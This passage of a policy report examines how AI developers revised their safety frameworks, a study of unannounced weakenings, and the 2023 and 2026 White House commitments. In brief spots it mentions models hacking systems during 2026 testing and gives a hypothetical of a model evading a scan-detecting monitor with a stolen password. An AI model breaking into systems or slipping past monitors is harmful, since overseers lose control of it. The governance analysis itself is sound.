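
That judgement is slightly harsh, because a narrower promise to pause survived. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would monitor models during pretraining, the first large stage of training. If one became at least as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. In some circumstances, it also promised to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks acceptable.

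Anthropic also changed some rules after failing to keep them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic (2026) argues that the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests. This is plausible, and the company deserves some credit for disclosing the failures. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that extends a deadline after missing it is learning from experience or lowering its standards.

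### The new wording in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay its own model until its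 overall safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose instead that Anthropic and a careless competitor are both about to finish a highly capable model. Anthropic has no clear lead, and the competitor cannot show that it has contained the risk, so neither promise applies. Anthropic can still pause but has not committed to doing so. A pause would probably set the company back most in this situation.

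Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in the post announcing version 3.0. The first was that the old thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. The second was that governments had moved slowly on safety and now gave priority to growth and competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

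In the policy, Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reported that the company had also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

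### What Anthropic offered in exchange

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also made new commitments to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. In each Risk Report, the company explains what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

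The policy's new provision on external review is more detailed than most. It requires Anthropic to obtain a review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It receives an almost complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

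Still, the reviewer examines Anthropic's report and does not necessarily test the model. Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable, and it can avoid the mandatory review by publishing a fuller report, which would benefit readers. Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

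### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that every AI company's safety promises were worthless. In a second post, he added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers mostly have to trust the company.

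The criticism about reliance is persuasive. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so readers knew that details would change. But Anthropic had also singled out the pause as notable in 2023, claimed in 2024 to be maintaining the broader commitment, and wanted others to copy the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks like this one as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

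Anthropic's strongest defence is that a pause by one company might achieve little if a less careful competitor took its customers and staff. But Anthropic could have made this argument in 2023, when it already thought it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone and hoped governments would act before it had to meet them. A promise conditional on competitors' behaviour from the start would have been less impressive but easier to keep.

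The argument from ambiguity is weaker. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can treat it as though it has, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic pointed out that uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies to act, but uncertainty is not much of a reason for a company to relax its own rule.

Anthropic also rejected the less honest option of keeping the promise but defining the higher levels so loosely that it could never fail to meet them. Removing the promise openly at least let people see that the policy had changed. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. The filters exist, but the explanation of why Anthropic built them is the company's own.

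The amendment process in Anthropic's policy gives outsiders little protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could remove a rule without advance notice just before the rule was due to apply.

### How other companies weakened their commitments

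Zhu's collection contains two versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a trial version published in December 2023 and version 2, published in April 2025. OpenAI promised in the trial version to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. OpenAI listed twelve changes at the end of version 2 but did not mention this one.

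OpenAI's list of changes disclosed a concession to competition but not the weaker commitment to outside testing. Under version 2, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic first allowed for competitors' conduct ten months later.

Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds less precise. In version 2.0 of its framework, AI progress had to accelerate substantially from 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x". In September 2025 the company replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates" and dropped the example, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Outsiders now have no figure to test the threshold against. Google DeepMind also began to allow its deployment decisions to take into account how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

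xAI changed who would carry out the external tests of its safeguards in August 2025, which Zhu counts as a weakening. Until June 2026, it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. It then replaced that figure with a general statement that it applies criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no public explanation from xAI for any of its four revisions. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening.

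Some companies changed their frameworks without changing the version number, which made the revisions easy to miss. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that match existing frontier capabilities without exceeding them.

### How Zhu measured unannounced changes

These examples could be unusual, so Zhu systematically traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. In this study, a commitment is any statement that a company will follow a practice, whether its wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

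Zhu then compared each material change with any account the company had published of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is "announced" if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments that includes it, but doesn't explain how it changed. Otherwise it is "silent".

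Microsoft only partly announced a change to its framework's review schedule. It used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without stating that it may now review the framework half as often.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, then:

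> Strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M
>
> Lenient rate = S ÷ M

Zhu could calculate the rate for eight of the twelve pairs, because xAI had published no account of the other four. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate is 252 ÷ 392, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30 per cent.

| Revision | Material changes, including additions | Existing commitments that changed: share weakened or removed | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
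|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
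| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 65% | No account | No account |

Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75 per cent of the existing commitments they materially changed. Naver, for example, dropped its fixed schedule for testing models, though it announced that it was replacing the schedule's performance criterion.

The figure of 75 per cent leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that three-quarters of everything companies changed made their frameworks weaker. If the new commitments count as improvements, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of all material changes. This second figure somewhat favours the companies, because a new statement that a company "may" do something counts as a commitment, and a company could add ten of those while removing one firm promise.

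### Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 2 April 2026, along with a redline, which marks every edit to the text. On its website, Anthropic said it had made two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, and some smaller edits for style and clarity. One update specified that a model would reach the AI research threshold by doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. The other made explicit that Anthropic could pause "even if not required by the RSP".

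Zhu traced this pair separately from the twelve. Of 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marks all five material changes, so both rates are zero when it is included.

Without the redline, a reader would have only the website entry and the changelog in the policy. These identify three of the changes. They mention that Anthropic altered how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, but not in which direction, so this change is partially announced. They don't mention a change in the comparison that determines when a Risk Report must cover an internal model. Therefore M = 5, P = 1 and S = 1:

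> Strict rate = (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40 per cent
>
> Lenient rate = 1 ÷ 5 = 20 per cent

In those last two cases, the redline shows where the words changed, but the reader still has to work out whether the commitment became stronger or weaker.

Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been almost unreadable, so a list of changed commitments would have been more useful. Instead, Anthropic wrote two sentences in the policy's changelog, calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and linking to its post. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's published account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words but contained only three discrete items, and it left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced or only partly announced.

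Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected independent tests of its security by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned". Anthropic removed this expectation from version 3.0 without announcing the change. A separate compliance document contains a more general statement that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

### How far to trust the figures

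Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. Other runs and versions of Claude checked the results, but no second person coded the documents independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Another reason for caution is that Claude was assessing Anthropic, its maker, and Anthropic's competitors, though Anthropic's results are not especially flattering.

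The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, agreement on the second question was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent from Zhu's codes, so the main finding does not depend entirely on one coder.

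The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, because she reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, though it drops to 49 per cent if one counts sections of a framework instead of individual commitments.

Weakenings were silent or partially announced 70 per cent of the time, and strengthenings 52 per cent. Zhu thinks this fits research on organisations that display their formal rules to outsiders and are quieter about loosening them. The difference almost disappears on the lenient count, at 33 and 30 per cent, so companies seem about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but more likely to be vague about a weakening. With only eight pairs and 54 strengthenings, this is suggestive at most, and Zhu does not claim that anyone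 meant to hide anything.

The strict rate is the better guide for readers trying to hold a company to its commitments, because they need to know what the company will now do and cannot learn that from "adjusting the update cadence."

### California's duty to justify changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define a material modification. (The EU code asks for a changelog of how and why a framework changed, which a company could also write in general terms.)

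A company can give a sincere and detailed reason for revising its framework without listing each commitment it changed. Anthropic did this with version 3.0. In its post, it explained why it no longer promises to pause unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic handles its legal duties under SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the California law may not cover promises that appear only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In March 2026 Anthropic revised the compliance framework's risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This stated reason doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter, and Zhu couldn't check because Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site where it hosts the document.

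So far the duty has not made companies' accounts noticeably more complete. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, especially as they came from different companies.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would take little work compared with testing a model, since whoever drafts a revision has both versions and presumably knows what the edits are for. A company might still hide one important weakening among 80 trivial entries, or describe a weakening as a clarification. But a regulator or journalist could check the list against the text, which isn't possible when the company gives only a general reason. Anthropic already does something similar for its non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)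 keeps the original wording of a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards, along with the target and completion dates.

### Whether a written rule required the pauses of 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

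Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no security or safety problem had caused it. His account and the conditions in the policy both suggest that no written rule required the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that he considered six weeks significant given the fierce competition among American AI companies. A company facing such competition would struggle to show the clear lead that the policy's first promise requires. He also argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that the whole industry needed enforceable standards, so he probably doubted that every competitor already had strong safety measures, which is the condition for the second promise. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change to these conditions.

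Some third-hand evidence suggests that Anthropic had reached its threshold for highly capable models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cites CASRAI, a research administration organisation. According to CASRAI, Anthropic had first written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, then changed this to "has met". Anthropic had revised the threshold in July. Even if the report is accurate, reaching the threshold would not by itself have required a delay.

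OpenAI also paused some training in 2026. Under its April 2025 framework, it would halt development if a model reached the highest threshold for self-improvement. If the company paused in response to an incident, without finding that a model had crossed a threshold that calls for a pause, that would be its own decision.

Anthropic's pause weakens the prediction that a company will stop only if a rule forces it to. Anthropic gave up time in a competitive market soon after its shares began trading. The pause may have hurt the company less than expected in the short term, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose on the news. Nolan also noted growing criticism from the AI safety community, which gave the company another reason to pause.

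However, the pause does not replace the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic was willing to do so in November. Under the 2023 policy, an outsider could at least have asked whether its safeguards met the required level before training resumed. Anthropic has said that it may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January, but it will decide for itself how much progress is enough.

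## What companies pledged at the White House in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic had joined two sets of voluntary commitments at the White House before Amodei delayed its next model. Joe Biden's administration announced the first in July 2023, and Donald Trump signed the second in September 2026. Outside experts help attack a company's models to find dangers under the 2023 commitments, while outsiders check whether the company's own controls work under the 2026 accord.

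### The eight commitments of 2023

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company. On 21 July the White House announced commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House published the final three-page text but not the earlier drafts, so it is hard to know which words the companies asked for.

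The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A smaller developer like Cohere might never have built such a model, and its promise would then have required nothing. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This brought weaker developers into scope, but the commitments still didn't cover a new model slightly less capable than the company's best, however widely people used it.

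The external part of the red-teaming commitment was fairly specific for its time. Companies promised a testing regime "drawing on independent domain experts" for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They would pay significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; models' use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The text specified who would test, when, and partly how, but not how much of the testing the experts would do or what a company would do about a bad result. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

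### What companies could show for them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signatories on their public conduct. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the commitments' text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

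The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple was last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
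| Internal and external red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The score for tracing content is high partly because companies that made no audio or visual models received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result.

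The study's two figures for the security of model weights differ because it reports two scores for Palantir. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir scores zero, as in the introduction, and 23 per cent if it scores 100 per cent, as in the detailed results. Security is the worst area either way, but companies also have the best excuse for publishing little about it, since describing their defences could help a thief.

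Eight of the 16 companies received the point for external red-teaming. Microsoft and Amazon could show only internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show tests that covered every risk on the list. Those two were also the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

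A company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero on it, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. In places, though, the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

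The scores also do not show that signing changed what companies did. The seven companies in the first round averaged 69 per cent, and the eight in the second averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommended that future commitments set a specific goal, define what counts as reaching it, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public reports. A report after six months, for example, could explain what a company had changed because of its promise.

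### How Zuckerberg's draft became the accord

By September 2026 the government had made more concrete testing arrangements with some developers. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to evaluate models before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. The government did not publish the resulting rules, and smaller developers complained (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

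The accord came about separately and much faster. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026), a report for Semafor, traces the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026) relays more of Semafor's account. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the major companies could accept before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support.

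Semafor based its original story on one source, and two others confirmed it. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico then spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the executives had lunch at the White House on 29 September. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg's role is fairly credible because several anonymous accounts agree on it, but they do not establish who wrote which sentence.

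The procedure partly resembled negotiation from a single text, but Zuckerberg, who wrote the draft, ran Meta, one of the companies that would have to comply. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, and his draft left out most of the detail that makes that code demanding. The other executives had only days to ask for more detail.

Six executives signed along with Trump: Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, as did the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. AMD's absence from the list is easy to understand because it mainly sells chips, but the absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder to explain, since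 both develop models and had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code.

### Four layers on one page

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It describes four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

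1. The company implements "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. It empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
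4. It designates an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from the internal and external reviewers and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The verbs are stronger than those in most summit declarations. "Implement", "empower" and "designate" describe actions a company either takes or does not, and the signatories wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not a law required it. They also promised controls to "ensure" that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This promise is better read as a goal than a guarantee, because no company can be sure of keeping it, as OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that summer.

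The accord is weak because it leaves key terms undefined. The National Law Review noted that it sets no qualifications for auditors, rules on their independence, testing methods or reporting requirements. It also does not require anyone to publish an audit or specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning.

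An audit of controls can also miss problems that a test of the model would find. Suppose a company has a monitor that raises an alarm when a model scans another organisation's network. The auditor stages 100 scans, the monitor catches all of them, and the company passes. The model could still break in with a stolen password, which the monitor wasn't designed to detect. Because the auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", the company sets the standard it is audited against, much as it sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments.

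In its treatment of outsiders, the accord is therefore not simply a stronger version of the 2023 text:

| Detail | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company, with independent experts | The company, with an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Trigger | Each major public release of a new model within scope | Training and deploying frontier models; no date or event for an audit |
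| Method | Red-teaming, with attention to five areas of risk | The outsider assesses whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Consequence | None stated | The company fixes the problems; nothing requires it to delay a release |
| Check | The company reports publicly on its testing | A board committee receives the reports; no duty to publish them |

The accord's main improvements are that its controls apply during training and that a committee of directors hears about failures. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, so a promise that covered only public releases would have missed them. But the public may learn less about the results than it would if companies kept their 2023 promise to report on adversarial testing.

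Rules for financial audits fill some of the same gaps. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the independent audit committee of a listed American company appoints and pays the outside auditor, who is barred from selling the company many kinds of consulting. The accord has a similar structure but does not specify who chooses the auditor, so a chief executive could. An independent committee may also have limited power at a company whose founder controls the shareholder vote, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

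Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits AI systems, so she would profit from stricter rules on who may do this work. Even so, the problem she describes in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article, is real (Desai, 2026). An evaluator could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and then issue a favourable report. A second company could hire an evaluator with no such ties and a much wider brief, and both companies would have kept the same promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. The National Law Review's similar list makes her diagnosis more credible, but it does not show that accreditation, which Schellman already has, is the answer.

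### What Amodei had asked for

Seventeen days before the lunch, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

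The accord contains a weaker version of the first step. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and could notice a problem while a model is still in training, whereas an external auditor could satisfy the accord by visiting once a year and reading records the company provides. On the second step, the signatories agreed only to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" and did not mention pace. The accord omits the third step, although the United States and China had just agreed to continue their separate dialogue on AI.

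Amodei signed anyway, but stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg also called it "a start", but posted that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

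One sentence in the accord suits all three men: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei can read it as a route to binding rules, Sacks can point out that it doesn't require any, and Zuckerberg can hope that any future law will follow his draft. This is constructive ambiguity, and "over time" also sets no deadline for Congress.

### The dates set in December

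Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA (2026) reported the timetable from a White House statement, which used stronger verbs for some steps than for others.

| Step | Date | Wording | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to", in CNA's paraphrase | The team's powers, and whom it answers to |
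| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed to", as above | The auditor's qualifications and independence, and the date of the first audit |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed to", as above | How much detail to publish |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed", in the White House's words | Whether all six share one standard, and who judges it |
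| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim to", in the White House's words | What the committee does if the company has not complied |

The companies committed to having minimum standards by 1 February, but only set a target for their board committees to meet by then. This is odd, because arranging a meeting is much easier than writing safety standards. Perhaps some companies still had to choose independent directors, or their lawyers did not want to promise what a board would do.

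The order of the steps is also awkward. Companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what to audit against. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be judging controls they had helped design, which is one of the conflicts Desai described. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then receive its first report a year later.

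The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean a common minimum for all six companies or a minimum that each company writes for itself. A common minimum would give auditors a basis for comparing companies, but it would require competitors to agree on how they do business. If each company writes its own, the companies would have set a date for something close to their existing safety frameworks.

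### When competitors write standards together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept that joint technical standards can benefit customers, so they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. But they often condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without examining their effects in detail.

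The six signatories could probably agree, without breaking antitrust law, to each have an outsider check its controls against hacking. Agreeing not to release new models before June would be much riskier, because customers would lose products that the companies would otherwise have competed to sell. Amodei's second step, coordination on the pace of progress, is therefore harder to carry out legally than anything in the accord. This may be one reason the accord mentions only standards and best practices, though none of the reported accounts of the drafting mentions antitrust.

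A safety motive would not necessarily protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous. Courts would give much the same answer to an AI company that defended a joint pause on safety grounds. The company could argue that a pause to fix a specific security flaw is narrower than a ban on bidding, but the risk would be considerable, since private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

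Trump's signature doesn't remove that risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were liable for fixing prices even though federal officials had known of their plan and tacitly approved it. Standards can also harm companies outside the agreement. If the six agreed to accept only one very expensive kind of audit, and customers came to insist on it, a small developer could argue that its larger competitors had shut it out of the market.

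The companies have lawful ways around much of this. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-approved voluntary agreements, and Congress could create a similar exception for AI safety. The simplest solution is for the government to write the standard, since a company that obeys a regulation has not made an agreement with its competitors. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for such a regulation. The accord's sentence about future laws may therefore help even a signatory that dislikes regulation, because a law could require what the companies cannot safely agree on among themselves.

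### A short text or a description of existing practice

The best argument for the accord is that companies that agree on very little accepted it. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, while Meta and xAI had rejected all or part of the EU code. One of them might have refused a longer draft, and the executives had about a week, while the EU code took more than nine months from its opening meeting to its final text. The National Law Review pointed out that a short list of responsibilities may also stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, because a company can update its controls as models change.

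Critics reply that the signatories promised little new. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously committed to them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had made a similar point three months earlier. It describes frontier developers as having "already adopted White House voluntary commitments" and counts this among the existing building blocks of a federal system.

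The critics are mostly right about outside scrutiny. Four of the six companies had already signed the EU code's safety chapter, which gave them a more detailed duty to let outsiders test their models. Meta and Nvidia had not, but Wang and colleagues had found evidence that both used external red-teaming by the end of 2024. For these companies, the new element is the audit of controls, which could cost very little or a great deal depending on who does it.

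The criticism is less convincing for the other layers. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention internal audit, so the promise of an internal team may require some signatories to create one. Writing down an existing practice can also be useful, because a company then has to explain itself if it stops. Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's quiet removal of its promise of outside access show that companies abandon voluntary practices.

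Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made a broader objection. He told AP that the only way to reduce the harm was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race that drives unsafe decisions. The accord does nothing about that race, and a company that delays a model because of a bad audit still loses customers to one that does not. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord to AP as balancing regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. But the accord leaves the word "independent" undefined, and defining it would not take away that freedom.

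The December timetable partly supports those who called the accord a start. Within ten weeks the companies had accepted dates missing from the original page, and the White House had published them, so journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But all the dates are for setting up the system. None of the announced steps requires a company to change, delay or withdraw a model when the auditor finds that its controls have failed.

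## What studies of consultation, bargaining and written principles have found

The EU code was drafted only once, with closed workshops for model providers, so its history can't show how much those workshops mattered. The other AI texts have the same problem. But researchers have compared procedures in other settings, mostly American regulation and online experiments.

### Bargaining over American regulations

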